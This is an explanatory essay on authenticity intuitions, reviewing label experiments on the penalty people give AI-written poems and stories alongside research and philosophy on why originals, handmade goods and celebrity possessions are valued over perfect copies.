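# Authenticity intuitions and public acceptance of AI systems

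## What authenticity means and how researchers measure it

An authenticity intuition is a quick judgment that a thing is worth more, or can be trusted more, because of its true origin or maker. People have long judged paintings, coins and family heirlooms this way, and psychologists now study the same reaction to work made by artificial intelligence. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports a study of six poems that ChatGPT wrote about impermanence, regret and memory. Each of 1,342 people in the United States read one poem and rated its creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that ChatGPT had written their poem and told the rest that a poet had. For first-person poems, the average enjoyment rating was 4.99 among readers told that a poet was the author and 4.58 among those told it was ChatGPT. For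 third-person poems, the averages were nearly equal, at 4.68 and 4.64.

Both groups read the same words, so the difference in ratings comes from what they believed about the author. The experiments therefore don't show how good AI writing is, as Raj explained in PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The AI disclosure penalty is the drop in ratings when people learn that AI made, or helped to make, the same item. A natural explanation is that readers find the chatbot's poem less authentic, but this is vague because people mean several things by "authentic."

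### Authentic in what sense?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a strong use of "authentic", meaning "of undisputed origin or authorship", and a weaker one, "faithful to an original". In *Authenticity in aesthetics*, Windsor and García Carril Puy (2026) argue that such uses share a basic meaning. To call a thing authentic is to assert that it truly has some feature it is supposed to have, and the context determines which feature.

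Lehman, O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Authenticity*, sorted 327 articles into three groups by what they mean by authenticity, and illustrated the groups with the country singer Waylon Jennings. Under *consistency*, Jennings is authentic if his songs express his own values, regardless of what the Nashville music establishment wanted. Under *conformity*, he is authentic if he fits the category of country musician, including the boots and hat. Under *connection*, his authenticity depends on whether he really played a certain guitar, or really came from a small farm in rural Texas. *The Psychology of Authenticity* identifies three similar types, which it calls values, categorical and historical authenticity.

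For work by AI, a slightly finer division is more useful. *True origin* is whether a work comes from its claimed source, such as whether Picasso painted a picture, and is in principle a matter of fact. *Expression of a maker's self* is whether a work truly conveys the values and beliefs of a person or a society. Lehman and colleagues count this as a symbolic kind of connection, though it could equally count as consistency. *Fidelity to a type* is how well something fits its category, as when an American steakhouse has leather booths, white tablecloths and ageing beef. *Craft* is the use of the right techniques and ingredients. *Moral authenticity* is the impression that a maker or speaker acts from values of its own.

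*Disambiguating authenticity* (O'Connor, Carroll and Kovács, 2017) tests the scheme that type, craft and moral authenticity come from. The scheme also includes a fourth kind, idiosyncratic authenticity, which is the historical quirkiness of, say, an old Manhattan alehouse. In the laboratory, 96 people tasted four pieces of chocolate, drawing a card before each one that described the producer in terms of one of the four kinds. All the chocolate came from the same package, but no taster guessed this. Against a reference price of one dollar, tasters offered 87 percent more on average, ranging from 76 percent more for the craft card to 94 percent more for the moral card. Because every card described some kind of authenticity, part of that premium may be what people would offer for chocolate with any story attached.

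O'Connor and colleagues tried to close this gap with an online study of 298 people about burgoo, a Kentucky stew that few outsiders know. They added a fifth producer whose description mentioned only high quality. They found that 58.7 percent of participants chose one of the four authentic stews and 41.3 percent chose the fifth, which they interpreted as a preference for authenticity. But they tested this result against an even split, even though people choosing at random among the five would have picked an authentic stew 80 percent of the time. Better evidence is that participants who chose an authentic stew offered more for it ($4.68 against $4.33), though this compares self-selected groups. The pre-test also suggests that people can tell the senses of authenticity apart only roughly, since the craft description scored highest on craft, at 5.66, but the type and idiosyncratic descriptions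 scored 5.52 and 5.55 on the same question.

Which of these can AI work lack? It lacks true origin only when someone passes it off as human. Put ChatGPT's name under the poem and its origin is in perfect order. Readers marked it down all the same, so if authenticity is what they missed, they missed it in some other sense. Fidelity to type looks like no obstacle either, since a machine-made sonnet has fourteen lines like any other. (This could change. If people come to treat human authorship as part of what a poem is, AI poems will fail on type as well.)

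Craft is a mixed case because some ways of using AI take more effort than others. One teenager quoted in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of what adolescents write online, objected to using AI to "fully generate art with no effort" but accepted using it for references or effects. The same teenager held that art is "supposed to be the expression of a human". AI work falls short most clearly on expression, at least on the common view that a chatbot has no inner life to express. One can dispute that view, or reply that the person who wrote the prompt was expressing something. Predicting a reader's ratings requires knowing which view that reader holds.

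Moral authenticity is harder to apply to chatbots. O'Connor and colleagues define it for organisations, as the sincerity of the choices behind their products. With a chatbot, people could judge the sincerity of at least two things, the company and the program, and someone may believe that the company has good intentions while doubting that the program has any.

### How a label experiment works

The poem study is a label experiment. In this design, the researcher takes one item, writes two or more descriptions of its maker, randomly assigns participants to the descriptions, and asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in taste, mood and prior opinion of AI, so the label is the only systematic difference between them.

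Perceived authorship is what a person believes about who made a work, whether or not the belief is true. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) measured it by asking Czech readers to guess who wrote the poems they rated. Poems they took for AI's averaged 1.6 for imaginativeness, and poems they took for a human's averaged 2.5. Suspecting AI authorship may have lowered the ratings, or readers may have found a poem dull and therefore guessed that AI wrote it, or both. Without randomly assigned authorship labels, the correlation can't show which happened.

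Random assignment shows that the label made the difference, but not which part of the label did. In an experiment by Porter and Machery, which *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses, one group read ten poems under the names of known poets, another group read them as the work of an AI program, and a third saw no author's name. The human label in that experiment signalled fame as well as human authorship. Raj and colleagues replaced "a poet" with "a participant in a prior study" after their first experiment, which removes most of the prestige. AI labels also carry extra associations. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers who see such a label on a news headline assume that AI did all the work.

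The answers usually come on a *rating scale*, often from 1 to 7, and researchers commonly average several related questions into one score. O’Connor and colleagues asked whether each chocolate was enjoyable, appealing, delicious and disgusting, and reversed the last. A gap of half a point means little by itself, because it depends on how much people's answers vary anyway. An *effect size* puts the gap in proportion. The usual one, called *d*, is

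*d* = (difference between the averages) ÷ (standard deviation),

where the standard deviation is the typical distance of a single answer from the average. For the first-person poems the enjoyment gap was 0.41 and the standard deviation about 1.55, so *d* is about 0.26. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Comparing these numbers across studies is risky because *d* can be calculated in different ways. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people each rated 28 images, half labeled as AI-made and half as human-made. The gap was 0.18 of a point, less than half the gap for the first-person poems, but the reported *d* of 0.51 is almost twice the *d* for the poems. Because everyone rated both kinds of image, the researchers could divide the average difference by the spread of individual differences, which works out at about 0.35 of a point. That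 spread is small because it leaves out the variation caused by some people giving higher marks to everything. Both ways of calculating *d* are legitimate, but here 0.51 means that a small gap turned up fairly reliably from person to person.

To explain why the label lowers ratings, researchers look for a *mediator*, a measured perception that statistically accounts for the effect. In another experiment by Raj and colleagues, 2,753 people read a short story by ChatGPT and rated, among other things, how much they enjoyed it, how authentic it seemed and how much effort had gone into it. For stories told in the third person, the AI label lowered enjoyment by 0.237 points and perceived authenticity by 0.440. Among people who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity was associated with 0.549 more points of enjoyment. The product of 0.440 and 0.549 is 0.242, which accounts for the whole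 enjoyment penalty. With perceived authenticity held constant, the label made almost no difference to enjoyment (+0.004).

But the same calculation can be done with perceived effort. The AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.229 points, and each point of effort was associated with 0.439 more enjoyment. Multiplying the two gives 0.540, more than twice the penalty to be explained. Among readers who perceived equal effort, the AI label was associated with enjoyment that was 0.303 higher. Both calculations are correct, but they can't both fully explain the penalty.

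So a mediation result does not prove that lower perceived authenticity causes the lower ratings. The experiments randomly assigned who saw the AI label, but not how authentic people judged the work to be. Someone who enjoyed a story for unrelated reasons may be readier to call it authentic, so enjoyment may partly cause the authenticity judgment. Or another reaction, such as being moved, may raise both ratings. Raj and colleagues have decent reasons to favour authenticity as the explanation: it accounted for the penalty in every experiment where they measured it, and its link to the ratings remained after they controlled for the other explanations they considered. A direct test has to vary perceived authenticity itself, as the producer cards did with the chocolates.

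### Liking, trust, acceptance and rules

The poem study measured liking, which is a response to the product. Liking, trust, acceptance and support for regulation are attitudes toward different things, but research on AI often moves from liking to the others as if they were all one attitude at different strengths.

Trust concerns whether people can rely on a source, which is separate from whether they enjoy the work. A reader can enjoy a novel without trusting its author. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews evidence on both enjoyment and trust. In one study, 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for liking and beauty when they carried an AI label. A separate set of 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, found that disclosing AI use reduced trust and that perceived legitimacy mediated the effect. Readers' complaints differ too. In *Understanding Reader Perception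 Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some readers who learned of AI's part in a text missed the feeling and sincerity of a human author, while others, in 144 responses, questioned the author's expertise and credibility. Careful fact-checking could answer doubts about expertise but would not help a reader who misses sincerity.

Ratings are an imperfect measure even of liking. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI, then measured how much they would pay, and how much work they would do, to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story, but it did not change how much they would pay, how much work they would do or how long they spent reading, even among the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more.

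Acceptance is a judgment about whether a particular use of AI is all right. The teenager who allowed references and effects but not full generation was distinguishing between uses, and could have kept to that distinction while admiring a fully generated picture. Wanting regulation is a further judgment about what everybody may do and what the state should enforce. Someone may dislike AI poems without wanting the law involved, or enjoy them and still want every one labeled. Regulation can also affect how people judge work made with AI. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, points out that if the US Congress requires creators to disclose AI use, the disclosure could itself trigger the penalty.

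### From a lower rating to a ban

Many steps lie between a reader taking half a point off a rating and a law against an AI system. The reader has to believe that AI did the work, either because of a label or because they suspect it. That belief has to change a perception, perhaps of authenticity or effort, and that change has to lower the rating or the reader's trust. Disappointment then has to turn into the view that the use of AI is wrong, and that view has to affect what people buy, boycott or protest against, and then whether they support labels and bans. A further claim would be that all this resistance is stronger where an AI system is more dangerous.

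Each link needs its own evidence, because establishing one is a poor guide to whether the next holds, as Abel's readers show. Randomly assigned labels give good evidence that beliefs about authorship change ratings. To learn whether people think a use is wrong, researchers have to ask them, and also ask whether they would still think so if the practice were safe and beneficial. Studying backlash requires records of what people did, and measuring support for a law requires questions about that law, including its costs. To test whether people object more to more dangerous systems, researchers need a separate measure of how hazardous each system is to compare with the strength of the objections.

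## Why originals are worth more than perfect copies

The first link in that chain is a belief about who made a thing, and it affects prices as well as ratings. The street artist Banksy once had a vendor in New York sell original canvases without his name on the stall. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy*, the vendor waited four hours for a first sale and then sold two canvases for $30 each, when each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. Self-interest explains some of that gap, since anyone who recognised a Banksy could resell it. But as Jarrett (2012) points out in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, resale prices depend on somebody wanting originals, so they don't explain why people want them.

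### Five experiments on duplicates

Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, tested two explanations. The first is *creative performance*: people value a work as the result of a particular act of making. This idea draws heavily on the philosopher Denis Dutton, who argued that even a painting is the endpoint of a performance. A copyist who matches every brushstroke has still done something different from the artist. The second is *contagion*, the belief that physical contact passes something of a person into an object, which would make a copy worth less because the artist never touched it.

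In each of the five experiments, participants read a hypothetical story in which somebody duplicates an original object, and the researchers varied the object and the circumstances. Duplicated artworks consistently lost value, but other duplicated artefacts, such as furniture, did not, according to an account of a talk by Newman published by a-n, a British artists' organisation. Newman and Bloom expect that the more an object's function matters to its value, the less its history does.

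In an experiment meant to isolate creative performance, 180 people saw two very similar paintings of a covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and half read that the second artist had seen the first painting and decided to copy it. Everyone learned that only one of each painting existed, which kept rarity constant. People who read about a coincidence gave the paintings similar values, while those who read about a copy valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high. Contagion can't easily explain this, because in both stories each painter had handled his own canvas. The copying story also involved no deception, since nobody passed the copy off as anything else.

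To test contagion, the researchers had to vary the artist's physical contact with the work. Newman's *The duality of art* describes a comparison between two authorised reproductions of an artwork, one by the artist and one by the artist's assistant. Participants judged the assistant's version to be worth substantially less, and the pattern did not extend to comparable objects that were not art. This suggests that touch matters, but an artist who repeats a work also performs again, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of touch from that of performance.

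The final experiment separates them better. In Jarrett's account, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, using a process that was either very hands-on or mostly done by machine. Newman reports that the stories held total effort constant, which matters because people also use effort as a sign of quality. The hands-on process raised the sculpture's value a great deal and the furniture's far less. The stories also varied how many pieces the maker produced. *The Vanity of Small Differences* (Liao, Meskin and Fletcher, 2020) quotes the finding that the effect of contact was much larger when there was one original than when there were 100.

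Still, a sculptor who works by hand has more control over the result and more contact with it. Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015), in *The mind in the object*, argue that control matters rather than contact. On their account, people value an art object highly when they see it as the maker's own expression, fixed in that one piece of material. Suppose a sculptor makes three clay models and a machine carves each into its own block of marble. Kreuzbauer and colleagues expect no loss of value, because each block carries a separate expression. If the machine carves one model into three blocks, they expect the value to fall, although the sculptor has touched none of the marble in either case.

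Their six experiments varied whether objects were handmade or machine-made, and whether the symbolic content came from a person or from software. The effect appeared for symbolic objects but not for functional or merely decorative ones, and they report that neither touch nor creative performance could explain it. I think they disagree with Newman and Bloom partly over terminology, since Newman and Bloom's "creative performance" already covers much of what they call expression.

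They also imagine a program that generates new Mondrian motifs that even an expert could not tell from the painter's own. Each motif would be as unique as a real one, but they expect ordinary people to value it less.

Contagion can't explain why readers in the label experiments marked down ChatGPT's poems, because nobody touches a poem on a screen. An explanation based on the maker's act or expression is still possible.

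### Is the copy the same work?

People can think a copy is worth less and still regard it as the same work. In *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (2014), Newman, Bartels and Smith asked people directly about sameness, starting with a small study of 37 students. As Yale Daily News describes it, participants read about a man who cast an object in plastic, found it deteriorating and recast it from the same mould. Those told the object was a tool were more willing to accept the new one as a continuation of the old than those told it was art. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports that people were also more willing to accept a duplicate artwork when the original artist had made it.

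In the second study, about 300 adults read about a painting called "Dawn". The story varied whether the artist had painted it himself or instructed an assistant to do so, whether the design was his own, and whether he considered it one of his finest achievements or a sell-out piece for a hotel lobby. The owners hired a different artist to make an identical copy, and mildew later ruined the original. Participants then judged whether the copy was "Dawn". Only who had painted the original made a strong difference. People were more inclined to say that the copy was not the same painting when the artist had painted the original himself.

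That is hard to explain by creative performance, because whether the artist had thought up the picture hardly mattered. Perhaps people base a work's price on the artist's achievement but its identity on the physical canvas. The role of touch is also uncertain, because the stories differed in the artist's effort too. The hands-on artist "spent several weeks" painting, while the other only gave instructions.

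Participants' explanations included "It is a copy, it has no soul." Newman, Bartels and Smith found it odd that people who appeal to something immaterial would insist on the original physical matter. But "heart and soul" is an ordinary figure of speech, and people who use it need not believe that anything has entered the paint. Newman stresses in Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* that the results concern what people think makes originals valuable, which may differ from what actually makes them valuable.

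Young children have had less chance than adults to learn a preference for originals from museums and auction houses, which makes Hood and Bloom's (2008) study, *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, useful. They showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, as the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains. Children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as the blanket they slept with, than for a favourite toy. The toy comparison matters because a child who simply distrusted the machine should have refused both swaps.

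In a second study, children often valued a possession of Queen Elizabeth II above its copy but showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object. Similarly, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom found in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* that five- and six-year-olds thought a copied hamster would keep more of the original's physical properties than of its memories.

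### Celebrity sweaters and moon rocks

The value of the Queen's possession owes nothing to her skill as a maker, so it is a purer case of contagion than a painting. *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* (Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, 2011) compared contagion with mere association and resale value as reasons for wanting celebrity possessions. Market demand played a role, but the paper concluded that contagion was the critical factor. *Magical thinking in auction biding* (Bownds, 2014) summarises later work by Newman and Bloom, in which people said they would pay substantially less for a well-liked celebrity's sweater if someone sterilised it first, but more for a disliked celebrity's.

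People seem to think a celebrity's touch adds value to an object like a residue that stays where it was left, rather than a germ that spreads. *Transforming Celebrity Objects* reports that when a celebrity's possession was altered, only the material the celebrity had directly touched kept the extra value. In 2025, Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted a plan to replicate the 2011 studies, before any replication data existed. The results should make it clearer how robust the original findings are.

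Newman and colleagues had studied mostly Western buyers. For *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues therefore asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that makes exact copies. Each person considered one object and its duplicate. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average three answers: what the object was worth, how much the person would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum.

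| Object | US, original | US, duplicate | India, original | India, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Famous artist's painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

For the sweater, the gap is 50 points among Americans but 11 among Indians, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a group of about 30. Americans and Indians both clearly preferred the original bone and rock.

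The first study found no reliable preference for the original among Indian respondents, perhaps because they cared less about an American president. Gjersoe and colleagues ran a follow-up with 609 people in which the sweater belonged to the respondent's favourite living celebrity. This time Indians did value the original reliably more than the copy, though by less than Americans did, so the cultural difference is one of degree.

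Gjersoe and colleagues attribute the difference to individualism. Where people value unique individuals more, they also value what those individuals touched or made. Earlier research suggests that Indians are not less sensitive to contagion, which was another explanation the researchers considered. Hindu children, for instance, were more sensitive to contamination than American children of the same age. Apparently, people must care who touched a sweater, and not only believe that something passes by touch, for the sweater to become precious to them.

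The individualism explanation is plausible, but the experiments compared two countries, which differ in many other ways, and did not measure how individualistic each respondent was. Indians also scored the copied sweater about 20 points higher than Americans did, which accounts for half of the difference in the original-copy gap between the two countries. They may have been thinking of the sweater more as a piece of clothing.

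The moon rock is a useful test of the theory because it has no maker and its value does not come from a particular person's touch. Respondents in both countries still valued a perfect duplicate about 30 points lower than the original, so true origin can evidently matter without creative performance or contagion.

### Currie, Dutton and Goodman

Philosophers ask whether people *should* prefer the original. Gregory Currie defends what he calls the transferability thesis, that two paintings differ in an aesthetically relevant way "if and only if there actually is a perceptible difference between them" (quoted in Bertamini and Blakemore, 2019, *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly*). On this view, a copy that looks exactly like the original is just as good aesthetically. Currie treats a painting much as most people treat a novel, where every accurate copy gives the reader the work itself.

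The museum evidence supports Currie more than the hypothetical stories do. Specker, Fekete and colleagues pooled 11 results in *Is a "Real" Artwork Better than a Reproduction?* and found a modest advantage for originals (an effect size of 0.32). But most of the studies showed originals in a museum and reproductions in a laboratory, and the advantage seemed to disappear once the researchers accounted for this. Because only three studies avoided the problem, they think it is too early to conclude that there is no effect. In *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen* (Chamberland, Perichon and Tremblay, 2026), 52 people saw 17 works in a Quebec museum and 52 saw them on a screen. The two groups did not differ significantly in how pleasant or intense their emotions were, or in how long they looked, although the museum setting should, if anything, have helped the originals.

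People expect a larger difference between originals and copies. Bertamini and Blakemore asked 246 people to imagine travelling to see a painting they loved and finding only a perfect reproduction on view. About half said they would not consider buying a ticket at any price, and 14 percent would pay full price. Yet tourists do visit copies. Lascaux II, a replica of part of a painted French cave that closed to the public in 1963, is the most visited Palaeolithic site in the world.

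None of this settles the dispute, because people can feel the same in front of two pictures and still value them differently. Dutton's objection is that forgery misrepresents an achievement. A listener may admire a pianist's speed and then learn that an engineer sped up the recording. The sound is the same, but the pianist did not play that fast. *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a Vermeer in 1937, and its value collapsed after people learned that Han van Meegeren had forged it. Admirers had credited a seventeenth-century painter with inventing something that a modern one had produced by imitation.

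Currie can accept much of this. He sets forgery and deception aside when he states his thesis, and Liao and colleagues cite him for the view that one work can be artistically better than another because it is a greater achievement. An honestly labeled copy of a Vermeer misrepresents nothing, and a viewer can admire what Vermeer achieved. Dutton's argument is therefore weaker against honest duplicates than against forgeries. The covered-bridge experiment suggests that ordinary people still apply it to honest copies, perhaps because they are pricing the copyist's own performance.

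Nelson Goodman argued that even if I can't now tell the original from the copy, knowing that they differ gives me a reason to look for differences and to train my eye until I can see them. The knowledge changes how I look at them today, before I have found any difference. Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers fit this argument, because they became much easier to spot once people could group them separately and compare them with real ones. Goodman also called painting an *autographic* art, meaning that "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine" (quoted in Brost, *Reconciling Authenticity and Reenactment*).

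Some evidence suggests that what people know about a picture changes how they look at it. In a brain-imaging study described in Anonymous Swiss Collector's *Neurologically speaking, ascribed “authenticity” matters to us*, participants who were told that a picture was fake said they searched it for flaws, even when it was genuine and there were no signs of forgery to find. Wolz and Carbon, in *What’s wrong with an art fake?*, found that people rated identical pictures lower when the label called them copies, and even thought less of the artist's talent. Goodman's argument requires that someone could learn to see a difference between the original and the copy, and the imaginary copying machine rules that out by stipulation. Outside thought experiments, he has a good reply, which is that nobody can be sure a copy is perfect.

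### Is contagion magical thinking?

Psychologists class contagion as magical thinking, which makes the preference for originals look like a mistake. Currie, in the talk that a-n describes, found contagion too illogical to explain the value of authentic works and pointed instead to the traces that an artist's making and thinking leave in the work. This is a more respectable reason to care about originals. A perfect copy would reproduce how those traces look, but its marks would lack the right cause, just as a moulded footprint is no evidence that anyone walked there.

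Liao and colleagues resist the conclusion that magical thinking about originals must be irrational. They draw on the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that encountering the real thing is an aesthetic experience rooted in the sense of touch, and that valuing it is defensible. She supports this partly by comparing it with emotions that attach to one individual. A parent would not consider a perfect duplicate a fair exchange for their child, and few people would call the parent confused.

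Their own studies used six tapestries by the British artist Grayson Perry, who designed them on a computer and had them woven by machine in Belgium. At the exhibition, 286 visitors rated the tapestries' artistic quality and how far they agreed with statements such as "Each tapestry contains the true essence of Grayson Perry." Each extra point of agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, went with a quality rating about 0.24 points higher. In an online version with 199 people, the figure was 0.23. Asking about quality was better than asking about price, which may only reflect what people think others would pay.

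Liao and colleagues tried to vary these beliefs by telling half the participants about the looms at the start and the rest at the end, but this barely changed the answers. The link between the beliefs and liking is therefore only a correlation, and the liking may have come first. Museum visitors who had just read that machines did the weaving still averaged 4.9 on the essence questions, above the midpoint of 4. Their idea of Perry's essence doesn't seem to have required him to make the work by hand, which fits Kreuzbauer's emphasis on expression better than it fits literal contagion.

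As Liao and colleagues say, such data can't show whether the preference is rational. That depends on what it is based on. The preference is hardest to defend in the case of the sterilised sweater, because cleaning doesn't change who wore the sweater or when. A buyer who pays less for it must either want the physical traces themselves or falsely believe that cleaning removed something else. This is a debunking argument, which challenges a judgment by exposing a bad cause behind it. Such arguments can also target intuitions about danger from AI.

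Valuing an original for the creative performance behind it is much less open to the charge of magical thinking, because a copyist really did do something different from the artist. But viewers rarely see the performance they are judging, so they have to infer it from clues. One of the easiest to use is how much effort the piece seems to have taken.

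## Why effort and handwork raise value

The *effort heuristic* is the habit of using the work that went into a thing as a sign of its quality. This shortcut is usually reasonable, because hours are easier to compare than merit and good work often does take longer. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt tested it in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004) with three experiments that varied the stated hours but not the work itself.

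In the first experiment, everyone read the same poem. One group was told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and the other was told 18. The 18-hour group gave the poem a higher combined score for enjoyment and quality, and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants read that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half read the reverse. Those who believed *12 Lines* had taken longer preferred it and thought it was worth more, while the other group tended to favour *Big Abstract*. Participants who called themselves art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

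In the third experiment, people rated pictures of medieval arms and armour. They read that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the last piece, and saw it in either a sharp or a blurry image. The longer time raised its ratings, more so when the image was blurry. So people seem to rely on effort more when they can't see the quality for themselves.

Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments in *“The Effort Heuristic” Revisited*. The painting result replicated on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but the poem result did not. They then ran a revised poem experiment on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, with mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

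A difference in design might explain why the effort effect was clearer for the paintings than for the poem. Participants in the painting study saw two paintings and two numbers, so 26 hours was obviously a lot. Someone who reads a single poem and learns that it took 4 hours may not know whether that is long for a poem. If this guess is right, the poem result is less worrying for research on AI, because most people already know that a chatbot writes a poem in seconds and a person doesn't.

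A painter who needed 26 hours may have been careful or just slow, so people have to interpret the effort. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) gave some participants the idea that good art takes effort and others the idea that it takes talent. A second experiment changed only whether participants first judged the quality of the work or the talent of the artist. In both experiments, participants inferred high quality from high effort only when they had the effort idea in mind. Cho and Schwarz conclude that people can form such rules for interpreting effort on the spot.

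People can value talent more than effort. In *Naturals and strivers*, Tsay and Banaji (2011) found that people favoured "naturals" over "strivers" with equal achievement, and that expert judges' choices did not match their stated beliefs. Tsay later found the same bias in judgments of entrepreneurs. According to Scientific American, a striver in one experiment needed 4.5 more years of leadership experience, or 28 more IQ points, to make up for not being a natural. The participants had earlier said that effort mattered more than talent, so surveys that simply ask people whether they value hard work should be read with caution.

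### Whose mark is it?

Kreuzbauer and colleagues attribute the value of symbolic objects to the maker's expression, and think that hours of work matter less than control over how that expression gets into each piece. Their first two experiments described handmade goods and varied whether the pieces differed slightly from one another. In one, 196 American adults read about hand-blown wine glasses. The description emphasized either the glasses' shape or their durability, and participants were told either that each glass varied a little or that a special technique had removed the variation. In the other, 360 adults read about handmade pocket watches, and the description emphasized cultural symbols, decorative leaf and flower motifs with no meaning, or accuracy. Participants rated the product's value from 1 to 9.

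| What the description stressed | Variation kept | Variation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass: shape | 6.87 | 5.82 |
| Wine glass: durability | 5.97 | 6.79 |
| Watch: cultural symbols | 7.15 | 5.77 |
| Watch: decorative motifs | 6.37 | 5.96 |
| Watch: accuracy | 6.81 | 6.34 |

Standardising the shape or the symbols lowered the glass's value by more than a point. Standardising durability raised it, which makes sense, since nobody wants a glass that loses its shine sooner than the others. The drops for the decorative and accurate watches were too small to distinguish from chance. Every glass in the first experiment was hand-blown, so handwork alone can't explain the differences. The line between symbolic and decorative is rather loose, however. Kreuzbauer and colleagues count the shape of a wine glass as symbolic and a leaf motif on a watch as decorative, but not everyone would classify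 them that way.

The third of the six experiments is the closest to AI art. It described a series of ten premium glass vases, made by automated machinery in every version. The versions differed in whether the designs came from a renowned glass designer or the company's "creativity algorithm", and in whether there were ten different designs or one design copied ten times. The 177 participants valued the designer's ten different vases most, at 7.33, and the algorithm's ten different vases least, at 5.71. When all ten vases shared one design, the designer's scored 6.59 and the algorithm's 6.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So making each vase unique added value when a person designed them, but did not do so when the algorithm designed them. Aesthetic quality probably doesn't explain this, because participants rated their own ability to tell an algorithm's design from a person's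 at only 1.57 out of 9.

Perceived personal expression more than accounted for the designer's advantage. Among people who saw equal expression in the vases, those who read about the algorithm gave higher ratings. Raj and colleagues found the same reversal when they analyzed perceived effort in ChatGPT's stories. This suggests that people don't object to the algorithm itself, though mediation analysis can't prove it. The designer was also famous and the algorithm wasn't, so part of the gap may be due to prestige.

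When Kreuzbauer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an average vase for the mass market, the penalty disappeared. Neither the source of the design nor the number of designs made a reliable difference. They take this as support for their theory, because people don't see cheap goods as anybody's personal expression. But their stated theory requires only a symbolic object and a maker in control, and the mass-market vases had a designer too. The theory would fit the result better if it also required people to see the object as the kind of thing that expresses somebody.

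The last three experiments measured how much value a copy loses. In the first, people read about a clay sculpture and judged what an exact machine-made duplicate would be worth, from −5 (a lot less than the original) to 5 (a lot more). The duplicate scored −1.31 if the artist had used mostly machinery on the original, and −3.79 if he had spent a long time touching the clay. This difference looks like contagion, but the duplicate also scored −3.20 in a third version, where the artist shaped the sculpture in his head for days and then touched the clay for half an hour at most, so as not to spoil the mental image. That score was about the same as when he followed his mental sculpting with long handling (−3.37).

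Kreuzbauer and colleagues conclude that touch is only one way to achieve control. Their evidence against effort as the explanation is weaker here. The pattern stayed the same when they left out how many days a sculpture had taken, but in both mental-sculpting stories the artist describes "an enormous amount of mental effort", so a reader who rewards hard work would give the same answers.

The next experiment, with 666 people, compared art with decoration. In the art case, a mathematical artist wrote his expression as an equation, painted it, and then wanted an identical second canvas. On a scale where 0 means equal in value to the first, the second canvas scored −0.18 if he painted it himself. If he hired a skilled craftsman, it scored −1.37 when the craftsman fully understood the work's meaning and −1.22 when he did not. Understanding helped only with a decorative painting, where the copy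 scored −0.73 if the craftsman knew the mathematical rule for beauty and −1.31 if he did not. Apparently anyone who knows the rule can make a decoration, but understanding an artwork's meaning is not enough to put the artist's expression into a copy.

The final experiment separates control from effort better. An artist drew a picture called *Wave Formations* on a computer and printed it once, and that print was worth $100,000. A second print scored −1.75 if the artist printed it and −1.67 if an assistant did, so who printed it made almost no difference. A hand-drawn copy scored −0.64 if the artist drew it, but about −2.2 if the assistant did. The assistant's drawing must have taken far more work than a printout, yet people valued it less, so effort by someone other than the artist doesn't seem to add value.

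### What people think passes into an object

These judgments make more sense if people hold a rough theory of how things are made. Judge, Fernando and colleagues describe a two-stage theory in *Lay Concepts of Art, Craft, and Manufacture*. An author thinks up the object, then the author or somebody else physically makes it. People suppose that properties of those involved pass into the result, so that an artwork carries the artist's state of mind and a handmade bowl carries some of the maker's "love". This theory covers contagion but is broader, because an idea can pass into an object without anybody touching it.

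In one study, 474 people in the UK read a short description of someone making an unnamed object with her hands and tools. She was an artist using her own original ideas, a craftsperson using age-old traditional ones, or a factory worker using a company's. Participants said they would be most upset if someone destroyed the craft object, less upset about the artwork, and least upset about the factory product, partly because the craft object seemed to contain more of the maker's positive feeling. The factory worker also used her hands, so handwork added little value without the right kind of author.

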